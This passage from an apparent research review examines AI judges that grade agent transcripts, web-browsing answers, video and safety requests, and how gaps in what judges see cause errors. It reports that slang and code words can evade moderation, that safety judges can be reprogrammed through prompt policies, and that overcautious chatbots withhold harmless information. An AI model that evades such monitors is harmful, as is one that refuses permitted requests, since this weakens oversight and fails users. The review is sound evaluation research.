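Four of the six kinds of fault, including a refund issued without the required eligibility check, left the agent's final reply unchanged. A judge that saw only the customer's request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the kind. It could not distinguish a faulty record from its twin because the text it read was identical for both. It flagged the twins just as often, so its paired discrimination was zero. When Mohammadi repeated the test with newer software running the same model, the share it flagged fell to between 20% and 26%, and paired discrimination was still zero.

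The same model, Qwen 2.5 14B, then received every step and an instruction to check each one. It flagged all 200 of these faults and none of 100 clean records. To isolate the instruction's effect, Mohammadi also showed the model every step but asked it to judge only the reply. Paired discrimination fell from 1.00 to 0.69. Giving the judge the instruction without the steps made no difference, because it still could not see the faults.

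The judge often missed false statements in the agent's reply even when it could see every step. For another kind of fault, Mohammadi ended the reply with one of four invented statements, such as that the agent had also canceled a subscription. The judge flagged one of the four every time it appeared, but flagged the other three in only one of 42 cases.

The faults were artificial, and the results were less clear when a model ran the support desk itself. Of the 13 episodes that a rule-based check marked as failures, the judge that checked every step flagged 6 and the reply-only judge flagged 11. But the reply-only judge also flagged 18 of the 47 episodes that passed, while the judge that checked every step flagged 4.

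### Four obligations for a judge's input

Xia and colleagues propose four obligations for the software that prepares a judge's input, each with a test:

1. The content the judge needs must survive the conversion to text. To test this, convert a message that consists only of a tool call and compare the result with the original record.
2. Each checker must cover the requirements assigned to it. To test this, violate every requirement on purpose and see whether the checker objects.
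3. A failed check must stop the pipeline. To test this, make a check fail and then try to carry on.
4. The judge must read exactly the file that passed the last check. To test this, change a file after the check and see whether the pipeline refuses it.

None of these tests needs a real judge. A stand-in program can take the judge's place and record what it would have read.

The omitted tool calls violated the first obligation. For the second obligation, the researchers created 34 violations in files that both checkers read. One checker caught 32 and the other 33. Both missed a tool result that belonged to no call, because they checked that each call had a result but not that each result had a call. They would presumably have passed a record that had lost a call but kept its result, which was the pattern in the original packets. One checker also had a hash comparison that could never fail,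 because it computed both hashes from the same text.

Neither checker examined the copies that the pipeline made for the judge. In further tests, the pipeline built a packet without its tool call and reported an error, but the next steps ran anyway and the stand-in judge read the packet. The stand-in judge also read a packet that the researchers had changed after the last check.

The researchers then added three controls and tested them on 19 constructed faults. Stopping the pipeline after any failure dealt with 11 faults, rechecking each file before use dealt with four more, and matching every tool result to a call dealt with another three. Without the controls, 14 of these 18 faults led the stand-in judge to read an altered or outdated packet. The 19th fault was a leftover script that the pipeline never ran.

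Each test also needs an input that should pass, to catch a control that rejects valid records. In these records, simulated customers made 40 of the 311 tool calls. A version of the matching check that looked for calls only in the agent's messages wrongly rejected the results of all 40.

The result of 18 out of 19 doesn't estimate how well the controls would work elsewhere, because the researchers wrote the faults with knowledge of the code and developed the controls on the same 30 records. They also know that the controls would miss a change to a packet's line endings made before the pipeline copies it. They chose this pipeline because they had already found the omission, so the study can't show how common such omissions are. The 30 records came from only 22 different user requests. The restored packets were still incomplete because they didn't identify which call produced each tool result.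 The researchers plan to try the tests on pipelines that other people have written.

### Details lost from photographs and video

Converting pictures to text can also remove information the judge needs. *EVIDENT* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that browse real websites for users. An answer counted as a true success only if it completed the task, the agent had seen the necessary evidence on screen, and that evidence supported the answer's main claims. The judge first turned each screenshot into text, including short descriptions of images and icons, and then graded the answer using only that text.

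In one task, an agent recommended a piece of furniture and mentioned its round top and slim legs. The product photograph showed both, and the human labeler marked the answer a success. The text extracted from the screenshot left out these details, so the later stages had no evidence for the claims. None of the three AI models that Nam and colleagues tried as judges marked the answer a success. This false failure came from an error in the text extraction, before the judge assessed the answer.

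The main judge did much worse overall when it was given the screenshots themselves instead of text extracted from them. With extracted text, it agreed with human labels on 89% to 97% of records, depending on their length, compared with 58% to 72% with raw screenshots. It had to read a long series of images either at reduced quality or a few at a time, and it lost more information that way than through extraction. With extracted text, its kappa with the human labels was 0.864 across 126 records. Agreement was lowest, at 86%, for tasks that depended on visual details, compared with 95% for tasks that depended on matching the user's words to a website's labels.

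Some of the remaining disagreements had other causes, such as different standards of evidence. When an agent reported that Oklahoma City had no active storm warning, the human labeler accepted its search results as evidence, but two of the three judges faulted it for not opening the city's alerts page.

With long videos, a judge can receive only a tiny part of the material. *PLAYLISTEVAL* (Islam and Song, 2026) presents a test built from seven collections of about 100 hours of video each. Every question depends on two separate moments in a collection, and the judge chooses the better of two answers that differ in visual details. A search program selects 64 clips of 30 seconds each, and the judge receives two still frames from each clip, along with the sound or a transcript.

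The best judge, Gemini 3.7 Flash, chose the intended answer for 75.4% of the pairs. People did so in 93.0% of their ratings on a sample of the pairs, but they had much better evidence. An AI model had already found the key moments for them in the correct parts of the videos, and they saw the differences between the two answers highlighted. So the gap of almost 18 points reflects differences in information as well as ability.

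Islam and Song examined 100 pairs that the strongest judges had got wrong and traced each error to its cause:

| Cause of the error | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| The search never retrieved the deciding evidence | about 61% |
| The search found the right clip, but neither frame showed the deciding moment | about 15% |
| The judge had the evidence but irrelevant clips misled it | about 16% |
| The judge had the right frame but misread it | about 6% |
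| The intended answer was probably wrong | about 2% |

In about three-quarters of these cases, the judge never saw the information it needed. One question depended on a label in a wildlife film that identified a fish as a spiny dogfish. The search found the right part of the film, but none of the 128 frames included the label. The four strongest judges all chose the wrong answer, apparently relying on a transcript passage that named another species.

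Better retrieval alone would not close the gap. Islam and Song gave three other judges only the two video segments that contained the evidence, about an hour in total, and their accuracy rose by just 3 to 6 points. The judges still saw only 128 frames, so they could miss the deciding moment.

The prompt also required judges to choose an answer, so they could not report that the evidence was missing, which Claude Opus 5 had in effect done with the blank steps. A judge guessing between two answers will be right about half the time, so if these judges were guessing, they probably lacked the deciding evidence for about as many correct verdicts as wrong ones.

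## Safety judges that lack the labelers' local and recent knowledge

An AI judge and a human labeler can see the same request but interpret it differently if only the labeler is familiar with its slang. This is a particular problem in safety grading, where the judge decides whether a request to a chatbot is harmful, because slang changes quickly and some people invent code words to get past moderation.

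Alloula, Licini and colleagues (*Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, 2026) tested whether adding the missing knowledge to the judge's prompt closes this gap. Under their safety policy, a grader first decides whether a request touches one of five categories (misinformation, self-harm, sexual content, child sexual abuse, or violence and hate) and how severe it is. The grader then applies a rule that high severity is unsafe and neutral information is safe. For example, a remark that women have historically faced discrimination falls under violence and hate but is safe because it is neutral. The researchers tested unfamiliar slang, which interferes with the first step, separately from unfamiliar rules, which interfere with the second.

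### Requests with unfamiliar terms

The first dataset has 194 English requests, 61 of them unsafe. Each refers to a word, meaning or event from after July 2024, close to when the training data of many of the judges ended. The writers tried to make each request impossible to grade without knowing the new term. For example, "Bombakhalas" describes something crazy that is about to finish, but a judge that had never seen the word might take it for a reference to a bomb.

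The second dataset has 779 requests in French, Arabic, Japanese and Korean, 310 of them unsafe. About half the requests depend on regional knowledge, such as local slang. The safe requests closely resemble unsafe ones, to catch judges that react to alarming words. In both datasets, labelers recorded the category and severity of each request and wrote a short explanation of any difficult term.

The 13 judges included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three models fine-tuned for safety grading. Each judge saw the requests under three conditions:

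- with no explanation
- with the labelers' explanation of the unfamiliar term
- with an explanation taken from a different request

The third condition is a control for the effect of extra text, like the unrelated source documents that Kumar and colleagues gave their judge.

Alloula and colleagues call a judge's tendency to change its verdict when it receives an explanation its context-sensitivity. If f(x | s) is the judge's verdict on request x under safety policy s, and c is the explanation, then over N requests

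context-sensitivity = (1/N) Σ 1{f(x with c | s) ≠ f(x | s)}

The term 1{…} equals 1 when the two verdicts differ and 0 when they match, so the result is the share of verdicts that flip. Verdicts can flip in either direction, so the researchers also used F1 scores against the human labels to measure how well the judges identified unsafe requests.

### What the explanations changed

The correct explanation raised F1 on the recent terms by an average of 0.06, or about 10%. Explanations from other requests caused no notable change, so the gain came from the content of the correct ones. GPT-OSS gained 0.09, while Qwen 3 did slightly worse. The older Llama 3.1 70B became competitive with GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 when given explanations.

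This is a modest improvement, given that these requests supposedly can't be graded without the explanation. A gain of 0.06, or 10%, implies that the average F1 rose from about 0.60 to 0.66, so the judges still made many errors after they were given the labelers' knowledge of the term. The gain may also understate how much an explanation helps a judge that doesn't know the term. Some judges reached an F1 of up to 0.67 with no explanation, and Alloula and colleagues suspect that those models had seen some of the terms in training or had guessed from the rest of the sentence.

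Explanations did not consistently help the judges on the multilingual requests. The researchers think most of the judges already knew the regional terms, since the terms weren't chosen to be unfamiliar to the models. Word counts support this view, as about 25% of the words in the recent-slang requests never appeared in a large sample of web text, compared with about 3% in the multilingual requests. Judges also changed about twice as many verdicts on the recent-slang set, and in both sets they changed more verdicts on requests with rarer words.

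Word frequency is a crude guide to what a judge knows, because a common word can acquire a new meaning. In one request, the basketball player's name "LeBron" was code for a sexual act, which turned an apparently innocent question about a neighbor's child into one about abuse. Explaining the term changed 38% of the judges' verdicts on that request. Another request asked why people online were writing "learn Chinese", a taunt aimed at athletes who perform badly. Explaining the taunt changed no verdicts, and probably should not have, because the question is harmless under either reading. When few verdicts change, it can therefore mean that the judges did not use the explanation or that their verdicts were already right.

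### When the policy differs from the judge's own

Labelers and judges may also need to apply a policy that differs from the usual one. A newspaper may allow descriptions of violence that a general chatbot would refuse, and a company in a country that restricts alcohol may treat a question about wine as unsafe. Developers usually handle this by putting their policy in the judge's prompt. Alloula and colleagues call the judge's tendency to change its verdicts accordingly its steerability. For a standard policy s and a changed policy s′,

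steerability = (1/N) Σ 1{f(x | s′) ≠ f(x | s)}

They first removed the policy from the prompt. Accuracy changed by no more than 0.02, which suggests that the judges had already learned a similar boundary in training. Then they tried two altered policies. One treated anything about self-harm as safe and anything about sex as unsafe. The other was stricter and treated any mention of the five categories as unsafe, even a question about where to find help for self-harm.

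On the multilingual requests, these changes should have altered more than 15% of verdicts, but the judges altered about 5% on average. To test whether the word "unsafe" contributed to the problem, the researchers gave the judges the same rules without mentioning safety and asked them to sort requests into "category 1" and "category 2". The judges then changed more than twice as many verdicts. The table shows balanced accuracy against the labels each policy implies, where guessing scores 50%.

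| Policy in the prompt | Multilingual, "safe" or "unsafe" | Multilingual, "1" or "2" | Recent slang, "safe" or "unsafe" | Recent slang, "1" or "2" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 67.2% | 68.1% | 66.4% | 67.5% |
| Self-harm safe, sexual content unsafe | 57.5% | 68.1% | 62.5% | 64.3% |
| Any mention unsafe | 54.1% | 55.9% | 63.4% | 62.9% |

With neutral labels, the judges followed the first changed policy on multilingual requests as well as the standard one. This is good evidence that they had understood the rule and that the rule's association with safety had interfered with applying it. But the neutral labels barely helped with the stricter policy. When the judges graded chatbots' answers to the multilingual requests under that policy, the neutral labels evidently led them to change many more verdicts, but not the right ones, and balanced accuracy fell from 68.4% to 49.4%, no better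 than guessing.

The judges found it easier to follow an absurd policy under which any mention of a ball sport was unsafe and everything else was safe. Most applied it correctly to more than 95% of a set of answers about sports and other topics. Most also followed it by calling the multilingual requests safe, although many of those requests were harmful. The Claude models and two small models, Tiny Aya and Nvidia's Nemotron safety judge, got more than 15% of the multilingual requests wrong under this policy.

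Some of this rigidity may be deliberate. Developers have reason to make a safety judge hard to reprogram, since otherwise anyone who can edit its prompt can have abusive material declared safe. The opposite tendency also causes problems, as with the judges described earlier that relied on an incomplete record of internet standards.

How rigid the judges were also varied with the policy and the data. On a sample of 1,000 answers from SORRY-Bench, a public benchmark, the judges were 78.2% accurate under the standard policy, 80.2% under one changed policy, and 73.2% under another. Alloula and colleagues also cite work by Weng and colleagues in which some judges adapted when a definition changed from strict to lenient.

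### Why the labelers' policy may not close the gap

When a judge disagrees with labelers about safety, giving it the labelers' policy makes the inputs match, but the judge may still grade by its old standard. In the multilingual test, even if every verdict that changed had changed correctly, more than a tenth of all verdicts would still have needed to change. The judges often didn't apply a clear rule, whereas the Thai bar examiners disagreed because no rule covered their difficult cases.

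An ordinary validation would probably miss this. If the team's policy resembles the one the judge learned in training, agreement with labelers will be high whether or not the judge uses the policy in its prompt. The team may then change the policy, for example to serve a new country, and assume that the judge follows the new one. High agreement under the old policy is weak evidence for that, because Alloula and colleagues found no significant correlation between a judge's accuracy and its steerability. The more context-sensitive judges were not more steerable either, so a judge that uses slang explanations well may still fail to follow a new policy.

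The safety standard a judge applies by default also depends on the model. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) asked six judges to rate 300 requests, mainly for financial or other regulated advice and for automated decisions about people. Llama 3.3 70B rated 81% of the requests safe, while Gemma 3 27B rated 13% safe and labeled most of the rest "dual use". Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of the answers to these requests unsafe, on the ground that an AI model should not give such advice. The other judges were much more lenient. The six judges' ratings were closer on violence and similar topics. The study had no human labels, so its results don't show which judge's standard is closest to people's.

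The steerability results have a similar limitation, because nobody graded the requests again under the changed policies. Alloula and colleagues worked out the correct labels for each policy from the categories and severities that labelers had already recorded, so we don't know how well people would have followed the new rules. The prompts also told the judges to answer without explaining, and a judge that reasons through the policy clause by clause might follow it better.

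### Showing the judge what labelers thought

A written policy can't list every case, so another option is to show the judge how people applied their norms to a similar case. *PrivacyAlign* does this for AI agents that handle personal information. In one of its scenarios, a charity's agent emails a foundation to request a grant for a health fair. The charity's bank records contain the fair's budget, which the foundation needs, and the account balance, which it doesn't. The email can fail by leaking the balance or by omitting part of the budget.

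The researchers themselves labeled two sample responses to each of 30 tasks and used those labels as the standard. Four AI judges then graded the same 60 responses with different amounts of help from labelers recruited online. The table shows the judges' average agreement (kappa) with the researchers' labels.

| Labelers' annotations in the judge's prompt | Kappa, leaks | Kappa, omissions |
|---|---|---|
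| None | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| Annotations on the other response to the task | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| Annotations on both responses | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| *Labelers' majority verdict, with no judge* | 0.62 | 0.39 |

In the third row, the judge has seen people's verdicts on the response it is grading. It could get a kappa of 0.62 on leaks by copying the majority verdict, so its actual score of 0.59 is poor evidence that it learned a norm. The researchers acknowledge this and treat the second row as closer to real use, where the judge grades a response that nobody has labeled.

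The improvement from the first row to the second, 0.09 for leaks and 0.08 for omissions, is therefore the better measure of what the judges learned about the labelers' norms. If people objected to the bank balance in one email, a judge can apply that objection to any other email in the same scenario. Such an objection is legitimate information about what people consider private.

However, even the second row may reveal part of the answer. Labelers compared the two responses side by side and mostly marked an omission when one response lacked something useful that the other had. A note that the first email left out the budget therefore suggests that the second included it.

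The individual judges' results don't fit the idea that they simply copied the labelers. On omissions, the judges that saw both sets of annotations did better than the labelers' majority. On leaks, GPT-5.5 improved from 0.59 to 0.67 when it saw annotations on the other response, then fell back to 0.59 when it also saw annotations on the response it was grading. It may have adopted some of the labelers' mistakes, though a sample of 60 responses is too small to be sure.

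*PrivacyAlign* also reports that the judges agreed more with one another when they were given the annotations. On new responses from 12 model runs, the average kappa between two judges rose from 0.47 to 0.71 for leaks and from 0.25 to 0.44 for omissions. This agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy, because judges that read the same annotations will tend to agree even where the annotations are wrong.

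The annotations had a known gap because the labelers saw a summary of the scenario, the user's instruction and the two responses, but not the agent's tool records or its stored memories of the user. The judge receives both when it scores responses for training. If both responses left out a useful fact from the records or memories, the labelers had little chance of noticing, and a judge that treats their annotations as complete could repeat the oversight.

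The slang explanations that Alloula and colleagues used are less likely to give away the answer, because they define a term and leave the judge to decide whether the request is harmful.

### How much the setting changes people's own labels

People's safety labels depend on what they know about a request, such as who is asking and why. *CASE-Bench* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) tested this by pairing each of 450 harmful-looking requests with two written settings, one in which answering would be safe and one in which it would not. About 21 people labeled each of the 900 combinations, far more than the handful that most safety datasets use.

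The setting had a statistically significant effect on people's labels (p < 0.0001), and Sun and colleagues conclude that people judge safety very differently depending on the situation. But the p-value doesn't measure the size of the effect, and with about 19,000 labels, a shift of only a few percentage points could produce a value that small. The test still establishes that a single label per request is the wrong standard for at least some requests.

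Judges that do receive the setting can use it fairly well. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *CASE-Bench* page, seven older models matched the majority label on 78% (GPT-4o) to 89% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) of the combinations.

*Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports a less controlled comparison. People relabeled requests from an existing safety dataset, WildGuardMix, and also described what each user was trying to do, usually in a single sentence. The new label differed from the old one on 27.5% of requests. Some of that difference must come from the new labelers and instructions rather than from thinking about intent.

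The new labels seem to be better training data. When the researchers trained the same small model on the original labels, its average F1 was 0.800. It rose to 0.811 with the new labels, and to 0.822 when they added the descriptions of intent. These are small gains for such a large change in the labels, perhaps because many of the changed cases were close calls.

### Harmless requests marked unsafe, and harm missed

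A judge that doesn't know the setting or the slang can flag harmless content or miss harmful content. F1 combines both kinds of error in one number, so the average gain of 0.06 doesn't show whether explanations mainly prevented false alarms or mainly helped the judge catch harm it would have missed.

False alarms are easier to find, because researchers can collect requests that sound worse than they are. In *CASE-Bench*, the mismatches between people and commercial models were most notable in the safe settings, where the models were too strict. In *Useless but Safe?*, Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026) measured how such strictness affects users. They gave chatbots 398 harmful-looking requests from people with harmless purposes, such as a marketing student who asks how to impersonate a celebrity on social media. For each request, they listed the facts that would serve the harmless purpose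 and counted how many each answer supplied.

GPT-5.4 supplied 31% of these facts when given only the request and 63% when also given the purpose. Its average harmfulness score rose only slightly, from 1.4 to 1.6 on a scale from 1 to 5. All 14 models in the study supplied more of the facts when given the purpose. The study tested chatbots, not judges, but a judge that sees only the request has the same reason to treat it as suspicious. If the judge marks the fuller answer as unsafe and developers train a chatbot on its verdicts, the chatbot will learn to withhold information it could safely have given.

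Missed harm is harder to find because nothing in the text looks wrong. Kempermann and colleagues collected advice of this kind. In one case, a user asks how to get in shape for a big event, and the chatbot suggests a moderate cut in calories. That is reasonable for a healthy 27-year-old runner but dangerous for a 17-year-old who has just finished treatment for anorexia. A blind judge can't tell the two users apart, and searching for alarming words would not expose the problem.

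Telling a judge the setting can also make it miss harm, because users can lie about the setting. Zheng and colleagues assumed that all users were honest, yet the harmfulness score of each model's worst answer rose by 0.6 to 2.4 points when users explained their purpose over several turns. Some of this rise comes from having more answers to choose the worst from, but the score rose less, by 0.2 to 1.8 points, when users kept talking without explaining their purpose. A judge usually can't check whether a user is really taking a marketing course, whereas a developer can check an explanation of slang against how people use the word. The judge therefore has to decide whether the answer would still be acceptable if the user's claim were false.

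## Protocols that match, test and report what each grader saw

Before a team gives labelers and a judge the same material, it has to decide what a grader needs to see to reach the right verdict. Equal inputs allow a fair test of the judge's skill, because a disagreement can no longer come from a document that only one grader had, but the graders can still both be wrong. If the safety of an answer depends on who is asking and neither grader has that information, the two may agree on nearly every answer and miss the same harm.

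A team can decide what to show graders by turning Kumar and colleagues' definition of adequate material into an exercise. For a typical output, the team writes down two situations in which the output would deserve opposite verdicts, then checks whether the material lets a grader tell the situations apart. For example, a statement that the tenant may keep a cat is right under one lease and wrong under another, so the grader needs the relevant clause. The exercise also helps a team decide what to leave out. A grader checking whether a cited passage supports a claim shouldn't search the web, because a search would address whether the claim is true, which is a different question.

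Some extra material is harder to classify, such as a discussion that may help a judge understand an answer but also repeats a claim. Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, had an AI agent answer a question, read six responses attributed to other people, and answer again. Six AI judges rated the final answer with and without those responses in view. Seeing the responses changed the ratings of identical answers, with some judges giving higher ratings and others lower. Six people repeating a claim is poor evidence that it is true. Guerra and colleagues compare the problem to clinical trials, where researchers often don't tell the clinicians who assess patients which treatment each patient received.

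### Validation with matched inputs

*The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) measured how often chatbots invent facts about their users. Each of 12 models received three facts about a user, such as a job, a hobby and a pet, and did six tasks, such as describing the user's home. The judge, Claude Opus 4.7, split the responses into claims and labeled each one as grounded in the three facts, a reasonable inference, a stereotype or a fabrication. Stereotypes and fabrications count as over-inference, and they made up 35% to 49% of claims, depending on the model. The judge needs little information to decide, because even a correct guess about the user counts as over-inference if the three facts don't support it.

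To validate the judge, one person labeled 400 claims, 100 from each class the judge had assigned. This labeler saw the three facts, the task and the claim, but not the judge's verdict or reasoning, so anchoring could not raise agreement. The labeler and the judge agreed on 89.8% of claims (kappa 0.863). On the simpler question of whether a claim was over-inference, they agreed on 95.0% (kappa 0.900).

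Sun and colleagues describe the labeler's and judge's inputs as matched, but the judge also had the chatbot's whole response and the user's true profile. The prompt instructed the judge to use the profile only for a separate accuracy check. They concede that the profile may still have influenced borderline verdicts. The labeler graded only claims the judge had extracted, so the validation could not reveal claims the judge had missed.

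In the few disagreements about over-inference, the labeler was usually stricter than the judge. Of the 100 claims that the judge had called reasonable, the labeler considered 14 to be over-inference. Of the 100 that the judge had called stereotypes, the labeler accepted six. Reasonable inferences are about three times as common as stereotypes in the full results. Weighting the sample to match gives an over-inference rate of about 45.5% under the labeler's verdicts, compared with the judge's 41.6%. With only one labeler, this difference may reflect one person's strictness, but it shows that the published rate can be off by several points even when kappa is 0.9.

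Giving both graders the same information doesn't validate the grading rule either. In one case, the user had asked for a weekend itinerary, and both graders marked as fabricated the claim that the user was planning a weekend trip. None of the three facts mentioned travel, and the rules didn't count the request itself as evidence. Someone using a different rule could reasonably call the claim obvious.

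Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, directly tested the effect of giving AI models the same information as human labelers. Three people with legal training read the majority opinion and the dissent in 110 US Supreme Court cases. For each opinion they answered 14 questions, such as whether it relied more on the text of a law or on its purpose. Ten AI models answered the same questions, once with both opinions in the prompt and once with each opinion alone. All ten models agreed more with the people when the prompt included both opinions, which the people had also read.

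Zheng and colleagues attribute the improvement to the matched reading condition. However, of the published prompts, only the one for a single opinion has a separate line telling the model to answer "unknown" if the opinion provides too little evidence. That line may have led the model to answer "unknown" more often where a person had chosen a side, so it could account for some of the difference between the two conditions. A cleaner test would change only the number of opinions.

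### A crossed design

Matching removes one cause of disagreement but doesn't measure how much that cause had mattered. A crossed design does, because labelers and judges each grade with full and with partial information:

1. Draw a random sample of outputs, and fix the rubric and the instructions.
2. Prepare two versions of the material for each output. The partial version is what the judge receives in normal use, and the full version contains everything the verdict requires.
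3. Assign labelers at random, so that some grade an output with the partial version and others grade it with the full version. Nobody should grade the same output twice, because people can't forget what they have read.
4. Run the judge on both versions in separate sessions, and repeat the runs to measure noise.
5. Have an adjudicator who has the full material, but has seen no verdicts, decide the correct verdict for each output.

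Suppose the shares of correct verdicts come out like this:

| | Partial information | Full information | Gain from information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelers | 70% | 92% | 22 points |
| Judge | 66% | 84% | 18 points |
| Labelers' lead | 4 points | 8 points | |

A team that compared fully informed labelers with a partly informed judge would find a gap of 92 − 66 = 26 points and would probably blame the judge. The crossed design divides the gap into two parts:

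26 = (84 − 66) + (92 − 84) = 18 + 8

Giving the judge the full material would close 18 points of the gap. The other 8 points are the difference between the graders when both have the full material. The gap can also be divided using the labelers' gain from the extra material, which attributes 22 points to information and 4 to the grader. The labelers gained 4 points more than the judge did, perhaps because the judge overlooked passages in long documents. The first division is more useful to a team that can change the judge's input, because it predicts the effect of that change.

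The partial column also shows how matching can mislead. A team that validated its judge under that condition would find it only 4 points less accurate than people and might approve it, although both are wrong on about a third of the outputs.

If the team doesn't have the resources for adjudication, it can compare failure rates instead. The comparison shows how much the extra material changes each grader's verdicts, but not whether the new verdicts are better.

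Guerra and colleagues provide results for the judge's row of such a table. Their judges gave a high rating to 73.3% of answers known to be correct when they didn't see the benchmark's correct answer, and to 97.5% when they did. Malaviya and colleagues came closer to filling the whole table. Both people and AI judges graded with and without context about the user, although the judges' instructions changed too.

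### Identical evidence packets

If a judge has to find its own evidence, a wrong verdict can come from a poor search or from misreading what the search found. To tell which happened, developers can save the exact material the judge had when it gave its verdict, called an evidence packet, and check what was in it.

In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) tested a fact-checker running on a 9-billion-parameter model, using 293 claims from existing benchmarks. The system first searched small collections that contained only evidence selected through the benchmarks' annotations. A single search put the complete reference evidence into the model's packet for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The system still answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that the benchmarks label as supported or refuted. For 33 of them, the packet contained the complete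 evidence, so a better search could not have helped.

The saved records also showed where these 33 answers went wrong. In 15 cases the judge declined to decide. In the other 18, it reached a definite verdict and an automatic rule overturned it. One claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honoring workers' contributions. The judge had the sentence that refutes this claim and correctly explained why, but then entered "supported" as its verdict. No supporting passage was found, so a rule that required one changed the verdict to "not enough information".

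The researchers then gave identical packets to ten judges from eight model families. Abstentions and overturned verdicts occurred there too, but the researchers didn't check whether each packet in this comparison contained enough evidence, so some abstentions may have been right. The search mattered much more when the fact-checker had to use the full collections, including about 20 million Wikipedia passages. Accuracy with a single search fell by 17 to 29 points, and more elaborate search procedures didn't recover the loss.

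Packets also help check a judge against people. Labelers who receive the judge's packet test how well the judge interprets it, while labelers who can search freely test whether the packet was good enough. If the first group agrees with the judge and the second doesn't, the search probably needs improvement. This comparison requires that the saved packet be the one the judge read, which the input checks proposed for agent records are meant to ensure.

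### Blind adjudication of a sample

Labelers and judges will still disagree on some outputs after a team has matched their inputs. An adjudicator can find out who was right, but should have the full material and reach a verdict before seeing the others. Seeing an earlier verdict can anchor an adjudicator, as it can a labeler. If the team also wants the adjudicator to compare written reasons, it should remove the graders' names and put the reasons in random order. The adjudicator also needs to be able to leave a case undecided.

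The sample should include outputs on which the graders agreed, or the review will miss their shared mistakes, as Audit-then-Score did. Suppose a labeler and a judge each pass or fail 1,000 outputs and disagree on 200. An adjudicator reviews 50 of the disagreements and sides with the judge in 30. The adjudicator also reviews 50 of the 800 agreements and finds that both graders were wrong in four. The estimated accuracies are

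judge: (200 × 0.60 + 800 × 0.92) / 1,000 = 85.6%

labeler: (200 × 0.40 + 800 × 0.92) / 1,000 = 81.6%

If the team had reviewed only the disagreements and assumed that every agreement was correct, it would have estimated the judge's accuracy at 92%. The estimate of shared errors is rough, because four in a sample of 50 is consistent with a true rate of about 3% to 19%, or between 25 and 150 shared errors among the 800 agreements. A larger sample would narrow that range, and a second adjudicator would guard against one person's leniency, which may have affected the TREC citation study.

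### A matched human baseline

An AI judge's agreement with people means little unless we know how well another person would have agreed with them. Many studies get this baseline wrong because they compare the judge with a pooled label, such as the median of several people's ratings, but compare the people with one another. Pooling cancels out some individual error, which makes the pooled label easier to match than one person's rating.

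The size of this advantage is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose each person's rating equals the true quality plus an independent random error with variance σ². The average squared difference between two people's ratings is then 2σ². If a judge is exactly as accurate as a person, the average squared difference between its rating and the mean of K people's ratings is

σ²(1 + 1/K)

If the judge and six people all rate with independent, unbiased errors of variance σ², the expected squared difference between the judge's rating and the people's average is about 1.17σ², compared with 2σ² between any two people. The judge therefore appears much closer to people than they are to one another, although it is no better than any of them. A matched human baseline removes this advantage by comparing each person with the average of the other five, which gives 1.2σ², almost the same as the judge's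 figure.

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) uses each person's agreement with the pooled rating of the others as the baseline for AI judges, and applies it to three collections of human ratings from software engineering. In one, six people rated how well 400 commit messages, the notes programmers attach to code changes, explained the reason for each change. On the half with the most disagreement, GPT-4's agreement with the pooled rating was 0.63 (measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but can handle ordered scales and more than two graders). A person's agreement with the pooled rating of the other five was 0.57, and the difference was not statistically significant. People's agreement with one another was only 0.40, so using that figure as the baseline would make GPT-4 look clearly better than people.

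In a second collection, where nine students rated the readability of code, the correction reversed the order. Mistral Large scored 0.28 against the pooled rating. People scored 0.23 against one another but 0.40 against the pooled rating of the rest, though their lead over the model was not significant either. *SciIntBench* used the same kind of unmatched comparison to validate GPT-5.5 as a judge. It measured the judge's agreement with the majority label but the labelers' agreement with one another, so the judge may have done somewhat worse than another person would have.

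Choosing items on which people disagreed adds a second distortion. This selection lowers agreement among the people, but it doesn't depend on the judge's ratings. He et al. tested the effect with summaries of code that three people had rated. They put one person in the judge's place and called a summary contested if the other two disagreed. On whether the summaries covered the right content, this human "judge" beat the human baseline by 0.48 for Java code and 0.39 for Python. On the same items, GPT-4-turbo beat it by only 0.26 and 0.30. An apparent win on contested items is therefore weak evidence that a judge is better than people.

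With six or more raters, a team can use half of them to pick the contested items and the other half to measure agreement. In this test on the commit messages, GPT-4 led the matched baseline by only 0.03. It still had a small, statistically significant lead over individual raters on the original set of contested messages.

In this method, "matched" describes what the researchers compare each grader's rating with, not what the grader read. Comparing the judge with a held-out person would still be unfair if people had the whole code change and the judge had only the message.

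### What the checklists ask for

Readers can check for a mismatch only if papers disclose what both graders saw. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni and colleagues) proposes 45 questions for anyone who uses an AI judge. The questions cover the judge's side well, including the final prompt, with any reference material and the input, and the metrics and baselines used in validation. None of them covers what the human raters saw, so a team could answer all 45 without telling readers whether the labelers had the same documents as the judge.

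*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) recommends that researchers document how they selected human evaluators, how well those evaluators know the language, and what expertise they have. These details give readers some idea of the evaluators' background knowledge, but none of the paper's four recommendations covers the material that evaluators read.

The paper also reviews 33 studies that used AI judges in multilingual settings. Of these, 23 compared the judge with human or reference labels in at least one language, but not always in a language where the judge most needed checking. One study built a judge for five languages but compared it with human ratings only in English.

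Guerra and colleagues call for evaluations to report what each judge sees. Reporting the same for labelers would add little work. A paper could print a few complete examples of what each grader received, after all cuts and conversions, and state how many items any length limit affected. It could also state whether labelers were allowed to search, which answer key they had, and whether they saw an AI verdict first. Complete examples are better than an assurance that the inputs matched. *The Personalization Mirage* gives that assurance, but its judge had material that the labeler lacked.

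### Where matching is expensive or impossible

Labelers' time is often the main constraint. In the legal study, each labeler needed more than an hour per case, so three people spent over 330 hours on 110 cases. Zheng and colleagues could not label all 489 cases in their collection because of the time required. A crossed design would also have needed a second group of labelers. A team with a limited budget can cross a small sample to find out how much the information matters, and use matched inputs for the rest.

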